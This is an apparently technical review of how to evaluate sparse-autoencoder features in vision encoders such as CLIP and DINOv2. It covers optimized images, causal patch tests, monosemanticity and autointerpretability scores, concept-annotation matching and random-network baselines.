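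In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used two copies of one photograph with different parts covered, a task that the MACO and VITAL studies later adopted. Accuracy was about 67% with either optimized images or photographs as references. With no references it was 60%, so people did better than the 50% expected from guessing even without any explanation.

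Nobody seems to have published such a test of optimized images for dictionary features. Gu and colleagues did not include optimized images among their explanations. Zhou and colleagues compared MACO with their diffusion sampler on dictionary features, but measured how clear the images were and how closely the raters' descriptions agreed. Raters can agree on a description that doesn't predict what activates the feature.

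The existing benchmark would allow a direct comparison. GPT-5.6-Terra could judge the same pairs after receiving each feature's top images plus either MACO images, edits or the same number of additional photographs. This control would show whether generated images help more than additional photographs do. However, all the test pairs are ordinary photographs, so an optimized image that correctly reveals a response to something absent from the dataset would not raise the score and might lower it.

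## Real photographs and optimized images as evidence of what a feature detects

The label "curve" can mean that a feature responds to curves in ordinary photographs, that the curve itself and not something beside it raises the activation, or that nothing else activates the feature. These claims need different evidence. Zhou and colleagues call both usual sources, top-activating photographs and optimized images, heuristic, and each has its own gaps:

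| Claim | Top-activating photographs | Optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to this content in ordinary photographs | Direct evidence | Weak evidence, since the images may be unlike any photograph |
| This property raises the activation, and not one that usually occurs with it | Weak evidence | Better evidence, apart from what the image prior adds |
| Content missing from the dataset also activates the feature | No evidence | Direct evidence, if the finished image activates the feature |
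| Nothing else activates the feature | No evidence | No evidence |

The last claim requires photographs from all activation levels, and even these cover only one dataset.

### The most active patch is not always the cause

Researchers usually show a top-activating photograph with a heatmap of the feature's activation. In a transformer, the heatmap can point to the wrong part of the picture, as with the CLIP feature that is active at an open mouth but also depends on eyes and a nose. Han and colleagues, who described that "roaring face" feature, developed causal feature explanation (CaFE) to find such dependencies. CaFE calculates how much each patch of the photograph contributed to the feature's activation at one token, working backward through the SAE's encoder and then through the layers of CLIP.

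Another feature, called "Despair", is most active on a patch of bare floor. According to CaFE, the activation comes from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature responds only if there is also a frowning face. Someone who labelled the feature from the heatmap might call it "floor".

Han and colleagues checked the method with a patch insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches of the photograph in order of importance, and recorded how much of the feature's activation returned. For example, say the full photograph gives an activation of 10. If the first four patches in one order bring it to 4, 8, 10 and 10, the average is 8. If another order gives 0, 1, 5 and 10, the average is 4, so the first order is better at putting the important patches early. Ordering patches by their contribution restored the activation much faster than ordering them by the feature's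 own activation. Ordering by contribution helped a little even for features whose heatmaps already marked the right place.

The test shares a weakness with optimized images, because a mostly blank image is also unlike any photograph. The two orders can still be compared, since both start from the same blank image. But a patch that restores the activation on a blank background may matter less in a complete scene.

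Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how often a feature's active patches lie away from what causes the activation. Before layer 9, they found few such features, all of them class token features. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the examples include "knight in armour" and "three". These judgments are subjective, but they suggest that heatmaps are a reasonable guide to most features.

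The exceptions can still be important. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three features that contribute most to classification is active nearly everywhere except on the animal. The heatmaps of these "Elsewhere" features, as the researchers call them, suggest that they detect background, but the activation disappeared when the researchers hid the animal. An optimizer that can change the whole image should therefore have to draw the animal somewhere to activate such a feature, though the researchers didn't test this.

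### Features that depend on very little or on the whole image

Some early-layer features depend on only a small part of the photograph, and the rest distracts the viewer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners. It responds only if the corner lies neatly within the patch grid, not if it is split across several patches. This is hard to guess from the whole photograph alone. Showing the most active patch separately made such features much easier to interpret. When optimizing an image for such a feature, leaving out the random shifts would probably help, since they keep moving the corner across the grid.

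Other features draw on much more of the image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured this in the last layer of three CLIP models. They cut two crops from each photograph, one shifted by exactly one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their position in the grid changes, and so does a thin strip of their surroundings. They then compared the feature's activation maps over the shared patches. Their score is the average distance the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, divided by the diagonal of the shared area. They averaged this score over the five photographs that activate the feature most.

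In the CLIP model with 24 patches per side, one feature has a score of 0.017, which means its activation moves by about half a patch. Another has a score of 0.32, or about ten patches, although the picture has hardly changed. Using thresholds chosen from the distribution of scores, Ro and colleagues placed 15% to 32% of each model's features in the unstable group. These features are active mainly on a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Such tokens tend to lie in plain background and seem to store information about the whole image. For these features, the heatmap's location means little. Optimizing the activation at one chosen patch also makes little sense, and it is safer to optimize the largest activation across all patches.

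A low score doesn't prove that a feature uses only local information. The feature for roaring faces would probably score low if its activation stayed at the mouth, even though it also depends on the eyes and nose. The shifted crops test whether a feature's activation stays in place, so they can miss dependencies that CaFE identifies.

DINOv2 also has features that aren't tied to any location in the image. The version that Fel and colleagues studied has four register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. Hundreds of features are active only on these tokens, and they respond to properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. A patch heatmap for such a feature would be empty, so viewers have to compare whole photographs.

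### What people can predict from each kind of image

The early human studies of optimized images tested neurons in InceptionV1 and made the images with the Fourier-based method of 2017. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted activations better from photographs than from optimized images. Experts did no better than laypeople, and photographs still helped more when the neurons were chosen for their especially clear optimized images.

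The test's format probably raised accuracy with both kinds of images, because participants also saw images that activate the neuron least and could sometimes find the answer by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect in a later version of the test with photographs. They replaced the most strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. By chance, participants would have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer. But elimination alone can't explain the photographs' advantage. When participants in the original study saw just one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with an optimized image.

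In their test with partly covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimized images and photographs helped people about equally. They also showed one group five photographs and four optimized images together. This group did no better than the groups that saw only one kind, so showing people both kinds is not enough for the two to complement each other.

Newer methods address part of this criticism. MACO images helped people predict class outputs where Fourier images did not, and VITAL images led to slightly better predictions than either for a few inner neurons. But neither study included a group that saw photographs instead, so it is still unknown, even for neurons, whether the newer images help as much as photographs, which did better in 2020.

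Such a comparison has not yet been made for dictionary features. The closest study is by Colin and colleagues, who tested about 6,000 SAE features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps, then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is the average activation in the photograph and 100 is the highest, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a supervised transformer. People can therefore learn something useful about dictionary features from this material, but it is unknown how much the MACO images contributed, because every participant saw all three kinds of evidence.

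Colin and colleagues also asked people to describe features and rate their own confidence. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5, but people's descriptions agreed less for its features than for those of any other model. A viewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a label is correct. Models whose features had more concentrated heatmaps generally scored higher on the clicking task, though this pattern is based on only six models.

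### Different routes to the same activation

An optimized image may activate a feature through different activations in earlier layers than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested for this in InceptionV1. They used the 2017 method to optimize images for the class outputs in the last layer, whose meanings are known. For each earlier layer, they compared the activations from an optimized image of a class with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

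The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were no closer to those for an optimized cat than to those for a photograph of a flower or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may have unusual colors or textures, which would affect the earliest layers, but they argue that an image meant to explain how the network processes photographs should also produce similar activations in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

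VITAL should do better on this check because it matches activations in several layers, though partly because it optimizes nearly the same thing that the check measures. There seems to be no published result for dictionary features, but one could compare an optimized image with the feature's top-activating photographs in each layer before the SAE. A low similarity would be a reason not to base a claim about photographs on that image alone, though the image wouldn't be wrong, because it would still activate the feature.

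Geirhos and colleagues also ask what one can infer from a maximum, even a perfect one. Suppose $c$ and $f$ measure how much curve and fur an image contains, each from 0 to 1, and two features have the values

$$a_1 = 0.9c + 0.1f, \qquad a_2 = 0.1c + 0.9f$$

Suppose two features are both most active when a curve and fur are fully present, and least active when neither is. Their optimized images could be identical, even though a curve without fur gives 0.9 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing the images with the highest and lowest activation can't guarantee better predictions of the activation on other images than always guessing the midpoint between the two values.

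The proof concerns guarantees for arbitrary functions, and the units of a trained network are not arbitrary. People who saw optimized images predicted activations better than chance. In the example, one photograph of a bare curve would also distinguish the two features. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore what a feature detects, not to confirm it, and always alongside photographs. People who can modify a network can also make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behavior on photographs.

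### The maximum of a region or a curve

A single optimized image is most informative if the concept is a direction and a higher value means more of the concept. Fel and colleagues suggest a different picture for DINOv2, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A token's vector is then a sum of several mixtures, for example one for the kind of animal, one for color and one for texture. Each mixture combines a few landmark vectors, or archetypes, such as "rabbit" and "cat":

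$$h = \sum_g \sum_j \alpha_{gj}\, a_{gj}, \qquad \alpha_{gj} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{gj} = 1$$

Here $a_{gj}$ is archetype $j$ in group $g$ and $\alpha_{gj}$ is its share of the mixture. The idea fits how attention works, because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads.

Under this hypothesis, a feature's value can't grow without limit. If the encoder row is $w$ and the mixtures can vary independently, the highest value, leaving out the bias, is

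$$\max_h\, w \cdot h = \sum_g \max_j\, w \cdot a_{gj}$$

so the optimum takes the best archetype from every group. Suppose "rabbit" adds 1 to the feature's value and "cat" adds 0.9, while "brown" adds 0.05 and "white" adds nothing. The optimized image shows a brown rabbit, with a value of 1.05. But a white cat still reaches 0.9, so the color hardly matters and the feature responds to cats almost as much as to rabbits. Photographs from a range of activation levels would show both.

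The evidence for this geometry is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. About ten archetypes per image were enough to reconstruct the patch tokens at least as accurately as their SAE did. Moving in a straight line from one token to another also quickly led away from real tokens, while a path through neighboring tokens stayed close to them. Other geometries could produce the same results. Even if the hypothesis is right, one layer's activations generally don't determine a unique set of groups.

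A network can also represent a concept as a curve in its activation space, as InceptionV1 does with the orientation of curved lines. The Goodfire post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In "shattering", each feature covers one small spot. In "compact capture", a few features serve as coordinates for the whole shape. In "dilution", features cover overlapping parts of different sizes. All three occurred on artificial data, while SAEs trained on real networks showed dilution. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one feature covers the cold end of a range of temperatures and another covers the hot end.

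These cases can produce the same optimized image. For example, three features might all respond most strongly to a curve at 30 degrees. The first responds only between 25 and 35 degrees, the second responds from 0 to 60 degrees, and the third is a coordinate whose value changes gradually around the whole circle. The optimized image for each shows a curve at 30 degrees, and only weaker activations reveal the difference. Goodfire therefore groups features by how their activity is related across many inputs and studies each group as a whole. Its results come from artificial data and a language model, so it is uncertain how often vision encoders behave the same way.

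### Testing one feature step by step

Stevens and colleagues ask for explanations that controlled experiments can test, and the methods above can be combined into such a test. For example, a hypothetical CLIP patch feature might have top-activating photographs of dogs carrying tennis balls across lawns, with heatmaps that mark the dog's muzzle. Possible labels are "tennis ball", "dog's muzzle" and "dog with something in its mouth".

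Before looking further, the researcher sets aside half of the photographs. Using the other half, the researcher draws random photographs from ten activation intervals, as Gorton did, here taking ten from each, and adds some on which the feature is inactive. The researcher views each photograph with its most active patch enlarged. Suppose the upper intervals also contain dogs with sticks, the lower ones contain dogs with closed mouths, and the inactive group includes tennis balls on a court. "Tennis ball" is then a poor label, but the other two labels remain possible.

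The researcher then generates ten MACO images from different random starting points, runs each through CLIP and the SAE, and discards those that activate the feature less than a typical top-activating photograph does. Suppose eight remain. Seven show a muzzle gripping something, and four of those also contain feathers, which appear in none of the photographs. The feathers could mean that the feature responds to dogs carrying birds, or they could come from overlap with another feature. Comparing the images' activations in earlier layers with those from photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did, would show how differently the encoder processes the two.

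The researcher then runs the causal patch test on the photographs, ranking the patches by contribution, as in CaFE, and restoring them one at a time. Starting from a blurred copy instead of a blank image keeps the scene somewhat more natural. If the muzzle alone restores 30% of the activation and the muzzle and stick together restore 90%, the object in the mouth matters. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen patches provides a baseline. Removing the stick from the full photograph should also lower the activation, and if it doesn't, something else in the scene can take its place. Shifting the crop by one patch shows whether the activation stays at the muzzle. If it moves elsewhere, the researcher should repeat the test using the feature's largest activation across all patches.

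The researcher records "dog with something in its mouth" as the label and "dog's muzzle" as its rival, then turns to the second half of the photographs. These supply 200 pairs of similar pictures with clearly different activations, drawn from the whole activation range and not just the top. One group of judges sees the label, another sees the rival, and a third sees neither. For each pair, the judges choose the photograph they expect to activate the feature more. Suppose the groups are right 80%, 62% and 55% of the time, respectively. With 200 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of at most about 7 points, so the first label is clearly better than its rival, but the rival may be no better than having no label. The patch-by-patch test by Chiaburu and colleagues, which scores a label by the correlation between predicted and true activations, also shows whether the label gets the location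 right.

The feathers need a separate test, because the 200 pairs may not include a dog carrying a bird. The researcher can collect photographs of dogs carrying birds, or edit birds into existing photographs, and compare them with pictures of dogs carrying other objects of similar size. If the birds raise the activation more, the label should mention them. If feathers raise it only in optimized images, the label for photographs can stay the same, with a note that the feature also responds to feathers in images unlike any in the dataset.

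## Measuring whether dictionary features are more monosemantic than neurons

Zhou and colleagues generated images for dictionary features and for neurons. The feature images looked much clearer, but a diffusion model supplied part of every picture. Scoring units on real photographs avoids this problem. Such scores usually favor dictionary features, but the size of the advantage depends on how researchers calculate the scores, and in one case the calculation also determines which kind of unit scores higher.

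### A similarity score weighted by activation

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar the photographs that activate a unit are. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of photographs $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image encoder, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit's activation on photograph $n$, rescaled so that the lowest activation in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, where each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two activations:

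$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of by the sum of the weights. The published scores can't have come from this formula, because some features score 1.00. That would require every photograph in the dataset to activate the feature fully, and all the photographs to have identical embeddings in the encoder used to compare them.

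A small example shows that the difference matters. Suppose a dataset has two photographs of cats, one of a car and one of an empty sky. The cat photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the car photograph. The sky photograph gets no weight because it activates neither unit.

| Unit | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Car | Sky | Score, divided by the weights | Score, divided by the number of pairs |
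|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for cats and cars | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Feature mainly for cats | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

For the neuron, the pair of cats has weight 0.5, and the two pairs with the car have weights 1 and 0.5. The score is therefore (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 2 ≈ 0.28. The printed formula reverses the order of the two units because it gives the neuron a higher score for responding strongly to more photographs.

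### CLIP's neurons and features

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the class token of a large CLIP model, with about 20 active features per image, and used DINOv2 to judge similarity. These are the scores for the last layer with a Matryoshka SAE, a type that nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one:

| Units | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 768 neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE with as many features as neurons | 0.16 | 0.82 |
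| SAE with 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| SAE with 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 |

About 90% of the features in the SAE with 768 features score higher than the neurons do, so the advantage doesn't come only from having more units.

The best scores are less informative. If a feature is active on only two photographs, its score is the similarity of that one pair, so two near-duplicates are enough for a score of 1.00. Because the largest dictionary has 49,152 features, it is more likely to contain such a feature, even though its average score is lower than the smallest dictionary's.

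The neurons' scores are also suspiciously similar, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 around an average of 0.0135. If the score measured what each neuron detects, some neurons should score higher than others. The scores are probably so similar because a CLIP neuron takes both positive and negative values. Rescaling therefore puts an ordinary photograph near the middle of the range instead of at 0, so nearly every photograph counts toward every neuron's score.

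Suppose a neuron has a rescaled value of 1 on 20 photographs of cats, 0 on one other photograph and 0.5 on the remaining 979. Two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01. The neuron's 20 top-activating images are all cats, but it scores only 0.011 because pairs of cat photographs make up 0.15% of the total weight. Subtracting 0.5 from each value and setting negative results to zero would raise the score to 0.6 without changing the direction in activation space.

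An SAE applies an activation cutoff to every feature, so part of its advantage may come from the cutoff rather than from better directions. The published comparison applies no cutoff to neurons. A fairer baseline would give each neuron a cutoff that makes it active as often as a typical SAE feature.

An SAE can also get cleaner features by leaving out much of what the encoder represents, which the score doesn't measure. With one active feature per image, the average score rises to 0.37, but the SAE explains only 31% of the variance in CLIP's activations. With 50 active features, the SAE explains 75% of the variance, but the average score falls to 0.07.

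### Do people see the difference?

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment in 1,000 comparisons with 71 participants. Participants saw the 16 top-activating images of one unit beside those of another and chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice agreed with the score in 79% of comparisons. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by 0.6 to 0.7.

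This is good evidence that the score ranks SAE features roughly as people would. It is weaker evidence about neurons, because people saw only the top-activating images, which have little influence on a neuron's score. The study included neurons and features from three SAEs, but the paper doesn't report separate results for pairs of a neuron and a feature. The paper's benchmark data record people's choice for every pair, so anyone could count how often they preferred the feature to the neuron, without needing a similarity encoder or a threshold. However, the pairs aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose them to cover the whole range of score differences.

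### The encoder that judges similarity

Features may score too high if the encoder used for scoring is related to the one under study. For example, an encoder trained on images and text may place a star and a sign with the word "star" close together, while DINOv2 may place them far apart. The SigLIP feature that responds to both would then score as monosemantic with the related encoder and polysemantic with DINOv2. Two related encoders can also share mistakes, such as grouping photographs by a watermark, and a feature that reflects the same mistake would then score higher.

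Pach and colleagues reduce this risk by using DINOv2 to judge CLIP. They also repeated the measurement with a smaller CLIP model as the judge. With that model, the neurons average 0.48 and the features of the SAE with four times as many units average 0.62. Because the two judges give scores on different scales, the gains can be compared as shares of the distance from the neurons' average to 1. The gain is 22% of that distance with DINOv2 and 27% with CLIP. The related encoder may therefore favor the features slightly, but it doesn't explain their advantage, since they also score higher than the neurons with DINOv2.

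Every judge of this kind compares whole photographs, so features for small or simple patterns tend to score lower. A curve detector's top-activating images might show a plate, a wheel and a bridge, which have little in common apart from the curve, so even InceptionV1's clearest curve detectors could look polysemantic by this measure. The same problem may explain why CLIP's SAE features average only 0.03 to 0.06 in layer 11 with DINOv2 as the judge, although they score much higher in later layers.

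### Directions across neurons, without an SAE

An earlier comparison, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), avoids the problem of neurons that are always active. It scores each unit by the average similarity of its five top-activating images, so the unit's response to ordinary photographs does not affect the score. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images using the layers of a trained network and was designed to match human perception.

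The experiment compared the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50, trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), with other directions in the layer's activation space. One set of directions came from K-means, which sorts activation vectors into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its center. With 256 clusters, one per neuron, the directions toward the centers scored clearly higher than the neurons. A small SAE also scored higher than the neurons, but lower than K-means. Its best average was −0.0188, compared with −0.0159 for K-means, on a scale with arbitrary units where higher is better.

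The result supports the idea that the meaningful directions in a layer often span several neurons, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the best way to find them. K-means also has a built-in advantage on this test because it groups images that the network represents similarly, and the score is higher for similar images.

Klindt and colleagues also supported the finding with a prediction test, in which a program picked which of two new images activates a unit more by comparing both with the unit's top-activating images. The program was right more often for the K-means directions than for the neurons, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. This held whether it compared average color, LPIPS similarity or class labels. The gain was largest for color and smallest for class labels, so much of the directions' advantage in this early layer may come from simple color grouping.

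LPIPS agreed reasonably well with human choices in the early layers of a ResNet50 but less well in later ones, so the study concentrates on an early layer. Its results are therefore little evidence about the object-like features near the end of CLIP or DINOv2.

### Predicting activations from captions

Similar top-activating images don't guarantee that anyone can describe what a feature detects. The patch-by-patch prediction test by Chiaburu and colleagues checks this. They call its result the Autointerpretability Score, after a similar score for language models, and calculate it in five steps:

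1. They train an SAE on the patch tokens of a vision encoder.
2. They divide each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA describes the texture, shapes and colors in each square.
3. For one feature, a language model from the Gemma family receives the captions and activations for five top-activating images and writes a one-sentence explanation.
4. The language model then receives this explanation and the captions for ten other images, five top-activating and five random, and predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
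5. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

One feature, with the explanation "green vegetation", scored 0.76. The model often predicted 9 where the true value was 5, but this hardly affects the score, which is a correlation and so measures whether the values rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

Shuffling the captions among the squares lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry information about the squares. But a feature gets a low score if LLaVA's captions never describe the pattern that activates it, however clear that pattern is to a person looking at the photographs.

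The user study compared the language model with 16 people on two features of bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. People saw the images themselves, with activations marked as low, medium or high, and predicted these levels for new images. They averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that the model and people find the same images easy. Because the study tested only two features, both clear, it can't show that the score ranks features by clarity as people would.

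Chiaburu and colleagues calculated several common metrics for 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. The Monosemanticity Score and the Autointerpretability Score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric. The only correlations beyond ±0.6 were among three properties of the dictionary: how many features are active at once, how similar its two most similar decoder directions are, and how far its decoder directions lie from real activation vectors. The researchers concluded that no single metric of this kind can establish that SAE features are interpretable.

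The conclusion is sensible, but three details make the missing correlations hard to interpret:

- The Monosemanticity Score in this study follows the printed formula, which favors units that are active on many images. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the SAE with the most active features got the highest score and the one with the fewest got the lowest.
- The judging encoder changes with the encoder under study. DINOv2 judges SigLIP's features, for instance, and SigLIP judges those of a supervised transformer. Scores from different judges are on different scales, as the two sets of results for CLIP show.
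- Two of the three SAE types are hardly sparse. The TopK SAE keeps 20% of its 12,288 features active, or about 2,450 per patch, to rebuild vectors of at most 768 numbers. The standard ReLU version keeps about half of them active.

The study also compares DINOv2's neurons with SAE features, using the ReLU version and bird photographs. In the final layer, the two scores point in opposite directions:

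| Units | Monosemanticity Score, printed formula | Autointerpretability Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| SAE features | 0.050 | 0.35 |

The neurons' lead on the first score may come entirely from the formula, as in the example with the cats and the car. The features' lead on the second is more meaningful, but the selection of units may have affected it. For both neurons and features, the researchers excluded rarely active units and kept the 200 with the highest average activation. That is about half of DINOv2's 384 neurons but less than 2% of the SAE's features. In earlier layers the comparison becomes unreliable, because the researchers had to exclude 127 to 181 of the 200 neurons whose true and predicted activations were both zero throughout.

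### Matching features to human annotations

Another approach compares features with concepts that people have already marked in photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses the 312 attributes in CUB, such as the color of a bird's legs, and the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It treats each feature as a binary detector that is positive whenever the feature's activation is above zero, and compares the detections with the annotations.

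The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of the feature's detections that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the concept's images that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. A feature that is active on 60 of them and on 20 others has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 score of 0.67. Because an SAE may have split the concept across several features, the method can add another feature that covers some of the 40 missed photographs. If the second feature is active on 30 of those and on 10 more photographs without a striped belly, the two features together have an F1 score of 0.82. The method keeps adding features, up to three by default, as long as the score improves.

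A feature can match a concept well because it responds to something that accompanies the concept. One feature matched to "sports ball" had four top-activating images, all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. This feature would probably get a high similarity score even though the label would be wrong.

To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect. The final sets contain 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes and 2,534 in which one kind of object disappears from a scene. The score for an edit is the change in how often the added attribute's matched features are active, minus the same change for the removed attribute's features. If the added attribute's features are active in 45 percentage points more of the images after the edit, and the removed attribute's in 35 points fewer, the score is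 0.45 − (−0.35) = 0.80.

The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. For CLIP, larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. On the bird photographs, a TopK SAE matched the annotations better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but its response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A good match on ordinary photographs is therefore not enough to show that a feature's label is correct.

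In both tests, features matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone also switched on or off, in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Some of these changes may come from flawed edits, since about a tenth of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic check failed a later blind inspection.

All the SAEs did much worse than logistic regression, which learns a separate direction for each concept from the annotations. CLIP's activations therefore contain information about these concepts that the SAEs don't isolate in one or a few features. The study doesn't include neurons, so it doesn't show whether the SAEs isolate more of this information than neurons do. Adding neurons would be simple, but each would need its own threshold, because a neuron that is positive on half of all photographs would be a poor yes-or-no detector with a threshold of zero.

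### Random dictionaries and random networks

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether the metrics distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. Their own two scores were clearly lower for the untrained SAE, and the response to edits was almost zero. The average Monosemanticity Score changed little, even when random numbers replaced the activations.

This is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Pach and colleagues found between neurons and SAE features. The photographs may be part of the reason, because any two bird photographs are already similar, which leaves less room for a feature to stand out. But the scenes in COCO are varied, and the score did little better there. Until someone repeats both measurements with the same formula and photographs, a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

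Randomizing the encoder instead of the SAE tests whether the features reflect what the encoder learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that SAE features of language models got similar automatic interpretability scores whether the underlying transformer was trained or had random weights. Clear features can therefore come from regularities in the data that even a random network preserves.

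Klindt and colleagues repeated their comparison on untrained convolutional networks and found that K-means cluster directions were more interpretable than neurons there too. This is plausible, because random filters still respond differently to a blue sky and a green lawn, so clustering their outputs will group photographs by color. There seems to be no published version of this test for SAE features of CLIP or DINOv2.

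Such a test would need to compare neurons with features in both the trained and the untrained encoder. If features scored 0.20 higher than neurons in a trained CLIP model and 0.15 higher in an untrained one, most of the difference would come from the photographs and the SAE, and only 0.05 could reflect something CLIP had learned.
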